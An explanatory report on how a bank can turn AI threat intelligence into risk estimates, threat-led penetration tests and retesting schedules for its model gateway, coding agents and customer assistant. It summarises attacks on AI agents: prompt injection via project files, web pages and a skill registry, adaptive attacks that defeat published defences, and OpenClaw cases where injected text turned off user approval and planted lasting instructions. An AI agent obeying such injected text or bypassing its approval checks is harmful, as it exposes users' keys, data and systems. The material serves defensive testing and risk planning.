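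### Which facts about an attacker should change the estimate

An attacker's sophistication is a poor guide to risk, although analysts often raise their estimates when a report describes an attacker as sophisticated. Among the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues examined, technical skill and the number of techniques were only weakly correlated with risk, and each accounted for less than a tenth of its variation. The way actors reached the model did not predict risk either. Four-fifths of them used the coding agent Claude Code, and risk scores were statistically indistinguishable between those who used only the chat interface, only the programming interface or only coding agents.

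The tasks the actors gave the model were more informative. The strongest marker was lateral movement, or moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Of the 832 actors, 54 used a model for this, and their average score was 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The highest-risk actors were also three to five times as likely as the rest to use certain methods inside a victim's systems, such as extracting stored passwords. The most and least risky actors used common methods, such as deceptive emails, about equally often. Guru and colleagues expect these differences to fade as more attackers use AI inside networks. They think the better sign of danger will become the software that attackers build around a model to let it link the stages of an attack without human help.

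These findings describe Anthropic's own score, not losses. The score includes actual or possible impact, so some activities may be associated with high scores partly because the researchers consider them harmful. To check for one form of circularity, the researchers removed technical skill from the score. The top six actors stayed in the same order, and the overall ranking barely changed.

The score also adds its parts together, whereas the loss formula multiplies them. Multiplying would make the whole score zero if any part were zero, and Guru and colleagues did not want to overlook a user who accidentally builds a dangerous program with no intention of using it, or a criminal who has built working malware but has no known victim yet. Adding makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate. It would be wrong for expected loss, which should be zero for an attack that cannot happen,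 however costly that attack would be.

The bank should therefore not put an Anthropic score into its formula, or double an estimated frequency because a group's score has doubled. The findings suggest that a report of a group using 40 techniques gives the bank little reason to change its estimate. But the bank should consider raising both the chance of success and the loss per event if the group's agents can reportedly get from a stolen gateway key to the customer database without human help.

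### Risk estimates and risk tolerance

A new estimate leads to action only if the bank has decided how much risk it will accept. Suppose the board will tolerate an expected loss of up to £150,000 a year from gateway compromise. The head of infrastructure can carry on as before if the estimate is £100,000, but if it is £186,000, somebody has to reduce the risk or ask the board to accept it. The estimate also helps the bank rank its tests. Witte explains in NIST's October 2026 draft guidance that entries in a technology risk register should feed into the organisation's overall picture of its risks, so the board can compare gateway compromise with other risks such as bad loans.

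NIST's preliminary draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) links threat intelligence to both risk estimates and risk tolerance, advising organisations to use insights about threats in risk calculations and in the criteria for ranking risks. This advice appears in its guidance on AI-enabled attacks. For the security of AI systems themselves, the draft says that organisations should calculate risk differently than for other software because AI is less predictable, but it doesn't say how. It also recommends academic papers as a source of intelligence, because new jailbreaks and prompt injections often appear there first.

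The draft advises organisations to re-evaluate their risk tolerance frequently and "modulate" it to match current threats. This could do harm if a bank takes it to mean that tolerance should rise with the threat. If the board responded to the £186,000 estimate by raising its limit to £200,000, the estimate would fall within the limit, but the bank would be no better defended. New threats are a good reason to review the limit, but they don't justify raising it. Tolerance should depend on what the bank can afford to lose and what it gains from the system. A board might reasonably accept more risk because the coding agents have become more valuable, or less because a single compromise could now expose more customers.

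Megas and colleagues acknowledge that their priorities are subjective and that the draft may change significantly. They took comments until 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller public draft later that year. NIST held three working sessions in April and May. In mid-November the project page, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and had no newer draft, so the December 2025 text is still the one to use.

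### The dispute over numerical scoring

Critics of numerical risk estimates argue that the data are too poor to support them. The international standard IEC 31010, which NIST quotes, says that quantitative techniques generally need high-quality data to give meaningful results. The gateway example supports the critics, since one missing number changed the expected loss almost ninefold. Attackers also choose their targets and adapt to defences, so last year's frequency of attacks may not apply next year. A precise figure can also be based on a guess. The 70% in NIST's health example is one organisation's opinion of a criminal group, but after two multiplications it becomes "$273,000", which looks like an accounting figure. A careful analysis can also cost more than it is worth to a small organisation that already knows it should close its gateway to the internet.

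Supporters of quantification reply that analysts who avoid numbers still make the same guesses. A rating of "high risk" also combines an opinion about frequency with one about loss without showing either, so nobody can check them later. The Open Group, an industry standards body, argues in its Open FAIR standard that executives can't set priorities if they know only that something is possible. It compares risk analysis to rolling dice, where nobody can predict the next roll but knowing that a result has a 1 in 36 chance is still valuable. IEC 31010 itself accepts that the discipline of a quantitative method can improve understanding even when the data are insufficient and the result is uncertain. The FAIR Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* praises NIST for including Bayesian analysis, Monte Carlo simulation and three-point estimates in its drafts. The institute's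 approval is unsurprising because it promotes its own quantitative method, but the techniques in NIST's drafts answer part of the criticism by showing how uncertain a result is.

The dice comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody can calculate the odds of a gateway compromise the way they can calculate the odds of two dice from their shape. The argument about hidden guesses is much stronger. If the bank used a five-point scale on which "unlikely" meant less than once in ten years, gateway compromise would be "unlikely" both before and after the six reports from 60 gateway-years, so the register would not change even though the expected loss had nearly doubled. Multiplying a likelihood score of two by an impact score of four wouldn't help, because the scores only show rank order and their product, eight, has no unit.

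Numerical estimates are useful to the bank for gateway compromise, where it can count events and ask its peers about exposure. They are much less useful for hidden instructions in web pages, where the evidence supports little more than a scenario and a break-even frequency. NIST takes a similar position, recommending "quantitatively informed qualitative decision-making" where purely quantitative decisions aren't possible. For both threats, the analysts should record the old estimate, the new one and the reason for the change, so that the bank can later check how accurate its estimates were.

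## Turning a report into a test

A threat report shows that an attack worked on someone else's systems. The bank still has to find out whether the attack would work on its own systems, and whether the monitoring team would notice. Financial supervisors have spent more than a decade developing a method for testing this, and the bank can use most of it for its AI gateway.

### From CBEST to DORA

The Bank of England and two regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, have run threat-led penetration tests since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST. Usually the regulators ask a firm to take part, but a firm can also volunteer. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide for participants, requires a "golden thread" through the whole exercise, which means testers must be able to trace each step of their attack back to a threat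 scenario and to a system that supports an important business service.

The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar testing framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018 and updated it in January 2025. Authorities could choose whether to adopt it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, made such tests compulsory for financial firms that authorities select, normally at least every three years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out detailed, binding rules that follow TIBER-EU's method. TIBER-EU explains how to carry out a test that satisfies both DORA and the regulation.

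The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, written for the large banks it supervises, divides the work as follows. CBEST has close equivalents.

| Role | Who fills it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | A few senior people at the bank | Manage the test, keep it secret and stop it if necessary |
| Threat intelligence provider | An outside company | Researches likely attackers and writes the scenarios |
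| Red team | Testers from outside the bank | Turn the scenarios into a plan and carry out the attack |
| Blue team | The bank's defenders, and sometimes its suppliers' | Defend as usual, without knowing about the test |
| Test manager | The authority's staff | Approves the scope and plans, and checks that the test follows the rules |

The bank's board approves the scope and remains accountable for the safety of the test.

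### The phases of a test

To scope the test, the control team first identifies the functions whose failure would do the most harm, then the systems that support them. An AI system is therefore in scope only if an important function depends on it. The bank might leave out its customer-service assistant, which cannot move money, but include the customer database that the assistant reads. The ECB also expects banks to consider their technology suppliers, so the control team would have to decide whether to involve the three model providers. The team also sets "flags", which testers must reach or obtain to show that the attack succeeded.

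The threat intelligence provider then collects two kinds of information. Target intelligence covers what an attacker could learn about the bank, such as leaked passwords, exposed software and details employees have posted online. Threat intelligence covers who might attack, why and how. Criminals can spend months on this research and break the law, whereas the provider has a few weeks and must stay within legal and ethical limits. The bank makes up for some of the difference by supplying system descriptions and details of recent attacks.

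At a selection meeting, the provider presents a long list of scenarios. The head of the control team chooses at least three, after hearing from the test manager and from the red team, which judges whether each is feasible. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the chosen scenarios must together include an attack on a service's availability, one on the integrity of data and one on confidentiality. One may be a "scenario-X", which can use methods not yet seen in real attacks. This could be valuable for AI because it would let the bank test an attack that uses instructions hidden in web pages, for which the evidence is too thin to support an ordinary scenario.

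The attack takes place on live systems and lasts at least 12 weeks under TIBER-EU. The red team reports progress to the control team about once a week. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as an account or information about the network, so that a single strong defence doesn't leave everything behind it untested. The control team should not switch off security controls or hand over the flags. Contracts forbid actions such as bribing or threatening employees and making uncontrolled changes to data. For destructive attacks, CBEST lets testers stop once they reach a position from which they could do the damage.

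Once the attack is over, the control team tells the blue team about it. The attackers and defenders each write a report, then replay the events together to compare what the attackers did with what the defenders saw. In a "purple team" exercise, they work openly together to explore what else could have happened.

Finally, the bank writes a repair plan. UK regulators follow the repairs for six to twelve months, or longer if necessary. Banks don't pass or fail under either framework. In its final attestation, the ECB certifies that the bank carried out the test according to the rules, not that the bank is secure.

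A full CBEST assessment takes nine to twelve months on average, including about 10 weeks for threat intelligence and 14 for penetration testing. AI security changes fast enough that a scenario based on a gateway flaw could be out of date before testing begins, so the Bank of England has the intelligence provider keep supplying new information during the test.

### Supervisors and AI systems

No UK or EU supervisor seems to have published a threat-led test that targeted an AI system. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* summarises 13 assessments. It mentions AI as a tool for attackers and as part of firms' growing dependence on technology. The most common scenarios were supplier compromise, social engineering and malicious insiders. Because the summary combines the results, a test may have reached an AI system without the summary mentioning it.

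Supervisors' recent work has mostly concerned attackers who use AI. The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Computer Weekly's *European Central Bank demands AI security action plan* reports that the ECB gave large banks until 31 October 2026 to submit plans for protecting themselves against AI-based threats. Supervisors have also begun to examine banks' own AI agents, according to Ofonagoro's *Banks Are Embracing AI* (2026), but this scrutiny falls well short of testing the agents with a live attack.

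The frameworks don't exclude AI systems, and their findings on conventional systems also apply to a gateway. In the 2025 assessments, testers exploited passwords stored in configuration files and shared drives, and weak separation between development and production systems. An attacker who has compromised a developer's machine at the bank could use either weakness to reach the provider keys.

### Extracting the techniques

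The bank can run a smaller test of its own without a supervisor's permission. Suppose its gateway runs LiteLLM, and the gateway's management pages are closed to the internet but open to developers' machines. The analysts have already graded Microsoft's account of an attack on a LiteLLM gateway and now want to build a test from it.

Planners first list what the attackers did. They then match each action to a technique in MITRE ATLAS, or in ATT&CK if that fits better, and check the technique names against the current versions.

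| What the attackers did | Closest technique | Use in the bank's test |
|---|---|---|
| Entered through the gateway's exposed interface | Exploit Public-Facing Application (ATLAS) | Change: start from a developer's machine |
| Read keys and passwords from the running gateway | Unsecured Credentials (ATLAS) | Keep, with decoy keys |
| Sent the keys out of the network | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (ATLAS) | Keep, with decoy keys |
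| Disguised programs as Linux services | Masquerading (ATT&CK) | Keep, with a harmless program |
| Prepared the server to mine cryptocurrency | Resource Hijacking (ATT&CK) | Drop |
| Used a stolen password to copy database records | Valid Accounts (ATLAS) | Keep, with decoy records |
| Added a login key and locked files | Account Manipulation (ATT&CK) | Keep the login key, drop the locked files |

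The labels help the bank look up defences and compare one test with another, but they leave out details that matter to a tester. For example, the test plan should include all three routes the attackers used to send out keys, because otherwise a bank that blocks only one would appear safe.

The analysts drop mining because it would slow down a live service and the bank would learn little about its keys. They drop file locking because it could hamper the clean-up. They also add a step from Mandiant's investigations of stolen model access, where the thief uses a provider key while working outside the victim's network. ATLAS calls this AI Model Inference API Access. Without this step, the test would end when the key left the bank, before the thief had cost the bank any money.

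The entry point needs the biggest change. The analysts gave only a B3 rating to the claim that the attackers used two particular flaws, and the bank may have fixed both. A test that depended on them would probably fail at the first step and show only that the updates work. A tampered package on a developer's machine is a more likely route into this bank, so the red team starts there. CBEST similarly encourages the use of real user profiles and live devices to make tests of insiders and suppliers realistic.

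### The objective, limits and stopping rules

The control team can state the objective in a sentence: "Starting from one developer's machine, obtain a provider key from the gateway and use it outside the bank before anyone stops you." This objective defines success but lets the testers choose how to achieve it.

For the test, the bank creates a decoy key with each of its three providers. The decoys work like real keys, but each has a £200 spending limit so that a mistake can't run up a large bill. The bank should also get the providers' agreement, since the last step uses their systems. It adds a few invented customers to the gateway's database so that testers can copy a record without taking real customers' data.

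The limits need particular care because the gateway carries the traffic of every application behind it. Testers may show that they could read customers' conversations, but they may not open or copy them. They may not alter any traffic, since a changed answer could reach a real customer or end up in the bank's code. They also keep a list of every file and account they change so the bank can reverse each change.

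The stopping rules say what happens if something goes wrong:

- If the gateway's response time doubles for more than five minutes, the testers pause and the control team checks the cause.
- If the testers obtain a working key that isn't a decoy, they stop and the bank replaces it.
- If anyone finds signs of a real intruder, the control team ends the test and tells the monitoring team which activity was simulated.
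- If the monitoring team is about to shut down the gateway or report a crime, the control team steps in.

The last rule is the hardest to apply. The bank also wants to test its response, so the control team should let the monitoring team investigate and isolate the developer's machine. But the control team has to step in before customers lose the service or the police start investigating the test as a real attack. It can do this only if at least one member is senior enough at the bank to hear about the alert in time.

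### What defenders should detect

CBEST test plans give the flag and the expected result for each step. The bank should also write down in advance what its defenders ought to see. Otherwise, people tend to decide after the test that an attack they missed was impossible to spot.

| Stage | Flag | What the defenders should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the gateway | Run a harmless command on its server | A developer's machine using pages meant for administrators |
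| Collect keys | Copy a decoy key | An unfamiliar program reading the gateway's settings or memory |
| Send a key out | Receive it on the testers' own server | The gateway contacting an address it has never used |
| Read the database | Copy an invented customer's record | A login to the database from a program other than the gateway |
| Keep access | Log in with a newly added key | A change to the service account's login keys |
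| Use the key | Get an answer from a model | Requests in the provider's records that the gateway never sent |

If the testers can't get onto the gateway within two weeks, the control team records a success for the defenders and gives the testers limited command access to the server. If the network then blocks every attempt to send a key out, the testers can work from another location and use the decoy they have already captured, so the bank still learns whether anyone checks the providers' usage records.

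Suppose the red team logged the arrival of the decoy key at 10:20. The monitoring team's records show an alert at 10:21, which an analyst closed at 10:50 as an ordinary software update. The detection tool worked within a minute, but the analyst lacked the information to interpret the alert. Without the replay, the bank might have concluded that it needed a better tool. The bank might fix the problem by giving the analyst a short list of the addresses that the gateway has a legitimate reason to contact. In the purple team exercise, the testers can send the key out by the other two routes while the analyst watches, to check that the list helps with those too.

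The repair plan should give each weakness an owner, a deadline and a way to confirm that the risk has fallen. The Bank of England warns that firms must check that a fix works in practice, not just install it. The head of infrastructure could mark "address list added" as complete on the day somebody writes the list. A target such as "an analyst escalates a simulated theft within 15 minutes" is harder to meet, but meeting it gives the bank much better evidence that the risk has fallen.

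### MITRE's emulation tools

Building such a test by hand takes time, so security teams often use software that repeats known attack techniques automatically. MITRE makes a widely used program for this, Caldera, and has been extending the approach to AI.

Cunningham and Dotter report that, as of May 2026, MITRE's project with industry had produced guidance and a structure for "playbooks", which set out an attack step by step. The first scenarios cover prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The supporting code uses Ansible, a tool that sets up computers from written instructions, and lets the tester choose which model to attack. MITRE planned to publish the code and to connect it to Caldera through new plugins.

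These playbooks suit the bank's assistant better than its gateway, where conventional tools already cover most of the steps. Being able to swap the model should be particularly useful, because the bank buys from three providers and could run the same attack against each. However, a playbook repeats only the attacks that someone wrote into it. It can show that the assistant resists those attacks, but not that it would resist the others a determined fraudster will try.

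### Why a model needs many trials

A conventional test step usually has a clear result, since a password that opens the database once will probably open it again. A model may ignore a hidden instruction nine times and follow it the tenth, so a single attempt is weak evidence. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that regulators have noticed the same problem in AI tools that firms use to look for weaknesses, and that firms need to validate these tools because their results can differ each time.

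Suppose the bank wants to know whether instructions hidden in a project file can make a coding agent contact the gateway's management pages. Its testers run 300 trials and the agent never does it. The attack's true success rate could still be about 1%. If it were exactly 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so 1% is approximately the 95% upper confidence bound. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this bound.

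An attack that succeeds 1% of the time is likely to succeed eventually if the attacker can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Trials without a success | Highest plausible success rate (95% bound) | Attacker's chance with 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
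| 30 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10% |

The last column shows the worst case consistent with the trial results, so the real figure may be much lower. The table also shows why a demonstration with 30 clean runs should give the head of software development little reassurance.

Defences are also hard to compare when few attacks succeed. If the agent obeys the hidden instruction in six of 300 trials before a change and three of 300 after it, the apparent halving of the risk may be luck. With three successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

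These calculations assume that trials are independent and have the same chance of success, which is often untrue in practice. Suppose the testers write 100 versions of the instruction and run each three times. If they get three successes, the average success rate is 1%, but all three may have come from one version. An attacker who finds that wording could then reuse it with a high chance of success each time. The bank should therefore record results for each version as well as the average. Running a single version 300 times would measure that version precisely but give almost no information about the others.

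For this reason, Sinha and colleagues recommend randomised tests under varied conditions, with separate methods for finding rare failures. For the coding agent, the testers could vary the project, the developer's request, and the instruction's wording and location.

Detection affects the attacker's odds as much as the model's error rate does. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a separate 5% chance of getting the attacker blocked, the attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being blocked, compared with 63% for an attacker who can make 100 attempts unnoticed. The bank may find it easier to detect one attempt in 20 than to reduce the model's error rate from 1% to 0.2%.

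Hundreds of attempts on the live system would alert the blue team and might cause harm. It makes more sense to run the trials on an isolated copy of the coding agent, with the same model, instructions and tools, and then use the most successful version of the attack once or twice in the live test. The trials give the bank a success rate, and the live test shows whether the monitoring team notices the attack.

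### Attackers who adapt

The testers also have to decide where their attacks come from. A fixed set, such as a public collection of prompt injections, takes little effort to use and gives results that the bank can compare over time. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes attacks that fail. Experiments published in 2025 found a large difference between the two.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute (a part of NIST that has since been renamed), describes a test of whether attackers could hijack an AI agent. The researchers used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles tasks such as email while some of the material it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed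 new attacks against this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time, so testing with only the existing attacks would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about seven.

The institute also found that giving the attacker 25 tries instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each try had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The smaller rise suggests that the agent nearly always resisted some attacks and was very likely to fall for others, so the simple calculation for 100 tries can overstate what an attacker gains by repeating the same message.

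*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, machine learning and human testers, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences for agents and beat all of them, with success rates above 50%.

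These percentages don't transfer directly to the bank. The models are old, and researchers often know more about a defence and can make more attempts than a criminal who sees only a chat window. A bank that limits how many messages a customer can send would slow an attacker's adaptation. But the experiments show that a defence's score against known attacks is a poor guide to its performance against someone trying to beat it.

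Replaying a reported attack is only a starting point. By the time the bank reads about a hidden instruction, its model provider may have trained the model to refuse that exact wording. The replay would fail even if the attack could still work with a small change. The reported version is also the one that somebody caught, and more successful versions may have gone unreported.

Replaying the reported attack is still worth doing first because it takes little time, and if it works, the bank has an urgent problem. If it fails, the testers should keep the attacker's objective and starting position but change the method. The bank can limit the testers' effort to match the attacker it expects, such as the lone professional at OC2 on RAND's scale. The testers should record how many attempts and hours they needed, because a system that takes three weeks to break calls for a different decision than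 one that takes a few hours.

Sinha and colleagues suggest treating a weakness that nobody can fully fix as a class, and each working attack as a separate vulnerability within it. If the testers find a sentence in a project file that makes the coding agent contact the gateway, the bank can block that sentence and close that finding, but the entry for prompt injection through project files should stay open. Preventing the coding agents' machines from reaching the management pages is the more lasting repair, because it would work however the attacker phrased the instruction.

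## Deciding what to test, how often and when to retest

The bank's models, software and likely attackers change within months, so it has to repeat some tests, drop others and add new ones as threat reports arrive. It also has to choose which tests to run, because skilled testers are expensive.

### Layers of testing

A testing programme can combine cheap tests that run constantly with expensive ones that run rarely:

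| Layer | What prompts it | Example at the bank | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | Any change to a model, its instructions, its tools or the gateway | Replaying known hidden instructions against a copy of the coding agent | Minutes of computer time |
| Red-team exercises | The calendar, once or twice a year for each important system | The test that tries to steal a provider key from the gateway | 5 to 20 tester-days |
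| Full-scale tests | A supervisor, normally at least every three years under DORA | A threat-led penetration test of the whole bank | Most of a year |
| Intelligence-triggered tests | A report that meets an agreed condition | Trying a newly reported attack on the assistant | Hours to two weeks |

The bank should run the automated checks every week even if it has changed nothing itself, because it rents its models and a provider may have updated one.

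A model's answers vary, so the bank needs a rule for when a check should block a release. Suppose it has accepted that a set of hidden instructions works on its coding agent 1% of the time, and each check makes 300 attempts. The bank should then expect about three successes per check. If eight or more successes block a release, chance alone will block about one in 100 releases when the success rate is still 1%. The check will detect a rise to 5% about 98% of the time, but it will miss a rise to 2% about three times in four. The bank can detect smaller changes by pooling the results of several checks.

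Red-team exercises are slower because people adapt their attacks to the defences. A full-scale test also covers the bank's staff, suppliers and managers, whose habits change more slowly than its software.

### How soon attackers exploit new flaws

Three years is a reasonable interval for testing how an organisation detects and handles an intruder, but it is far too long for individual software flaws. Two cases from the cloud security company Sysdig show how quickly attackers can act. Times in the table are in UTC.

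| | Langflow | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw allowed | Running code on the server without logging in | Reading the gateway's database without logging in |
| First public advisory | 17 March 2026, 20:05 | 20 April 2026, 21:14 |
| First attempt Sysdig saw | 18 March, 16:04 | 26 April, 04:24 |
| Delay | 20 hours | 5 days and 7 hours |
| Result | Attackers copied passwords and keys | No confirmed theft |

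Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes attacks on a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents and retrieval systems. The evidence comes from decoys that Sysdig put online within hours of the advisory. The first attempts only checked whether the flaw worked, and attackers stole credentials about 25 hours after the advisory, although the paper's subtitle refers to attackers compromising "AI pipelines in 20 hours". Sysdig knew of no public exploit code at the time and concludes that attackers worked from the advisory's description of the flaw. It recorded six source addresses in 48 hours, but four sent identical attacks and probably belonged to one operator.

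The LiteLLM attacker was slower but better prepared. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker went straight for the three database tables that hold application keys, provider keys and the gateway's settings. Clark counts 36 hours from the flaw's appearance in GitHub's global advisory database to the attack. LiteLLM's maintainers had published their own advisory almost four days before the global listing. A bank that followed the maintainers' page would have had more than five days to act, while one that relied on alerts from the global database would have had a day and a half.

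Official lists can be slower still. Neither flaw was on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities when Sysdig published its findings. In June, CISA added a different LiteLLM flaw, the one that lets attackers run commands, although version 1.83.7 had fixed it by late April. Wiz found that attackers often start exploiting a flaw in open-source AI software as soon as the fix appears in the public code, before the flaw has a CVE number. CISA's list can confirm that an update is urgent, but the bank should not wait for it.

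Installing one urgent update isn't enough either. Version 1.83.7 also fixed the database flaw that Clark describes, but eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) says that the gateway's faulty token check affected every version before 1.84.0. A bank that installed 1.83.7 in April and then marked the gateway as safe would still have had the faulty token check.

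These cases largely answer the bank's question about how soon attackers exploit gateway flaws. The head of infrastructure had agreed to change the update schedule if attacks on software the bank runs began within days of a flaw's disclosure. The bank runs LiteLLM, so gateway updates should no longer wait for routine maintenance. But in both cases anyone on the internet could reach the servers, whereas only the bank's own staff and applications can reach its gateway. An attacker would first have to get inside, and Sysdig's figures don't show how long that takes.

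Sysdig puts the median time to install a fix at about 20 days, which is far too slow for either case. It recommends detecting suspicious behaviour on running servers, and it sells products that do this. The advice is still sound because every Langflow attacker who got in ran a command and sent the output to an outside address, and a defender can watch for that without knowing about the flaw.

### Triggers and deadlines

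If the bank waits for a report before deciding how to react, the debate may take longer than the attack. It can agree triggers and deadlines in advance:

| Trigger | What the bank does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A serious flaw becomes public in software the bank runs | Install the fix or block access, then search the logs for earlier intrusions | 12 hours if outsiders can reach the software, three days if only staff can |
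| MITRE ATLAS changes a relevant technique's label to "realized" | Read the case study and try the technique on an isolated copy | Two weeks |
| A new actor attacks AI systems in the financial sector | Compare its aims and methods with the existing tests and fill the gaps | One month |
| An agent gets a new tool, data source or permission | Run the automated checks, plus a short red-team exercise if the agent can now do more damage | Before release |
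| The bank has an incident or a near miss | Repeat the attack on the repaired system | Before closing the repair |

The 12-hour deadline is shorter than the 20 hours in the Langflow case, which leaves some margin. Blocking access is often quicker than installing a fix, and a fix may not exist yet. The three-day deadline is a judgement based on the extra work an attacker would need to do to reach the gateway.

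When a new flaw is published, the bank needs to know whether it runs the affected version and who can reach it. It doesn't need testers to prove that an attack would work. Testers are more useful beforehand, when they can, for example, send the infrastructure team an invented advisory on a Friday evening and time how long the team takes to find every copy of the affected software. The automated checks also help because they make testing updates faster. If testing an update takes a week, the bank has to either install it untested or stay vulnerable in the meantime.

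A new actor may change a test's objective more than its methods. The bank's gateway test, for example, checks only for stolen keys. If the bank's sharing group reported that the ransomware group Qilin had attacked another bank's gateway, the testers should add a second objective, such as gaining enough access to shut the gateway down.

If too many reports triggered tests, there would be no time for other work. A report should trigger a test only if the bank has the kind of system that was attacked, the analysts have graded the claim at least "possibly true", and a bad result would lead the bank to change something. Other reports can still affect a test's place in the queue.

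### Ranking the tests

The bank can compare tests by the loss that each day of a tester's time is likely to prevent:

**value per tester-day = frequency × loss × chance the test prevents the loss ÷ days**

A test prevents a loss only if it finds a fault and the repair stops an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. If the gateway testers have an 80% chance of finding a serious fault, and repairing it has a 50% chance of stopping the attack, the chance of both is 40%.

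| Test | Frequency per year | Loss per event | Chance | Days | Value per tester-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection of coding agents through project files | 0.5 | £100,000 | 0.6 | 5 | £6,000 |
| Gateway, before the sharing group's report | 0.05 | £2 million | 0.4 | 10 | £4,000 |
| Gateway, after six compromises in 60 gateway-years | 0.093 | £2 million | 0.4 | 10 | About £7,400 |
| Gateway, if the six came from 600 gateway-years | 0.0107 | £2 million | 0.4 | 10 | About £850 |
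| Poisoned training data | 0.005 | £5 million | 0.2 | 20 | £250 |

Data poisoning would cause the largest loss but has the lowest score. The bank expects it only once in 200 years, and a test is unlikely to help because the bank doesn't control its providers' training data and could do little more than change provider.

The report moves the gateway test from second place to first. If the same six compromises had come from ten times as many gateway-years, the test would stay second but be worth much less. It would save £850 a year for each day of testing, less than an assumed tester cost of £1,000 a day, although a repair that lasted several years could still justify it.

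The scores make the order look more certain than it is. Across the 90% range for the gateway's frequency after the report, the gateway test's score runs from about £3,400 to £12,800. Even if the £6,000 for prompt injection were exact, there would be only about a 65% chance that the gateway test was worth more. The order would also reverse if the gateway test's chance of preventing a loss were below about a third instead of 0.4. The order doesn't matter if the bank can afford both tests this quarter.

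The bank should also compare total savings, because a half-finished test may find nothing. Suppose it had only ten tester-days before the report arrived. The prompt injection test had the higher daily score but would have saved £30,000 in total, compared with £40,000 for the gateway test. Choosing prompt injection would have been right only if the bank could have used the other five days for work worth at least £2,000 a day.

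When planners can't estimate how often an incident will happen, they can calculate how often it would have to happen for a test to be as valuable as another. The bank couldn't estimate how often criminals would use a web page to manipulate its assistant, but it expected each incident to cost £500,000. If a five-day test had a 50% chance of preventing that loss, it would match the gateway's £7,400 per day of testing at about one incident every seven years (0.15 a year). The experts can then say whether they expect incidents more often than that.

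The bank can also use the formula to decide when to retest. Just after the bank has repaired the faults the testers found in the gateway, the chance that another test would prevent a loss might drop from 0.4 to 0.05. The score would then fall to about £930, even if the frequency stayed the same. It rises again as staff change the gateway and attackers find new methods. A gateway that changes every week therefore needs testing more often than one that has barely changed in a year.

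### Techniques that many attacks share

Testing every reported attack separately would be wasteful, because many have steps in common. MITRE (2026) used this approach in its investigation of OpenClaw, the AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer. It broke four cases from January and February 2026 into ATLAS techniques and drew them as a graph:

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, took credentials for connected applications from a settings file and used the chat window to run the agent's skills.
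- Researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill on a public registry. They also exploited flaws in the registry's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.
- A researcher built a web link that changed the agent's settings when a user clicked on it, which made it possible to turn off requests for the user's approval and run commands outside the agent's isolated environment.
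- Researchers at HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. The agent ran a program that added lasting instructions to its future prompts, so the attacker could keep sending it orders.

The most common techniques were prompt injection, making the agent use its tools and changing the agent's settings. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls techniques like these, which different attacks share, "chokepoint techniques". A defence against one of them can stop several attacks, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

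MITRE's table of techniques also shows where tests are most needed. It lists defences for many techniques, such as stopping an agent from using its tools on untrusted material, but defences against changes to the agent's settings were listed as still under investigation. The bank can't look up a solution to that problem, so it should test whether text that its coding agents read can make them change their own permissions.

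MITRE goes too far when it treats a technique's maturity as a proxy for how likely it is in practice. Researchers produced all four cases, over ten days, on one new and popular product. The cases show what is possible and perhaps what interests researchers, so a count of their techniques is weak evidence of what criminals will try at a bank.

The bank can do the same exercise with its own attack paths:

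| Attack path | An agent obeys outside text | Attacker reaches the gateway's management pages | Attacker reads stored keys | Attacker uses a key outside the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a project file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tampered package on a developer's machine | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provider key left in public code | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden text on a web page the assistant reads | Yes | No | No | No |

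Use of a key outside the bank appears in three of the four paths, so testing whether anyone notices it is worthwhile, but by then the thief is already spending the bank's money. Blocking access to the management pages covers only two paths but stops them before any key is stolen. The bank should add up the expected losses on the paths each measure would block, and consider how early it would block them, instead of just counting the paths.

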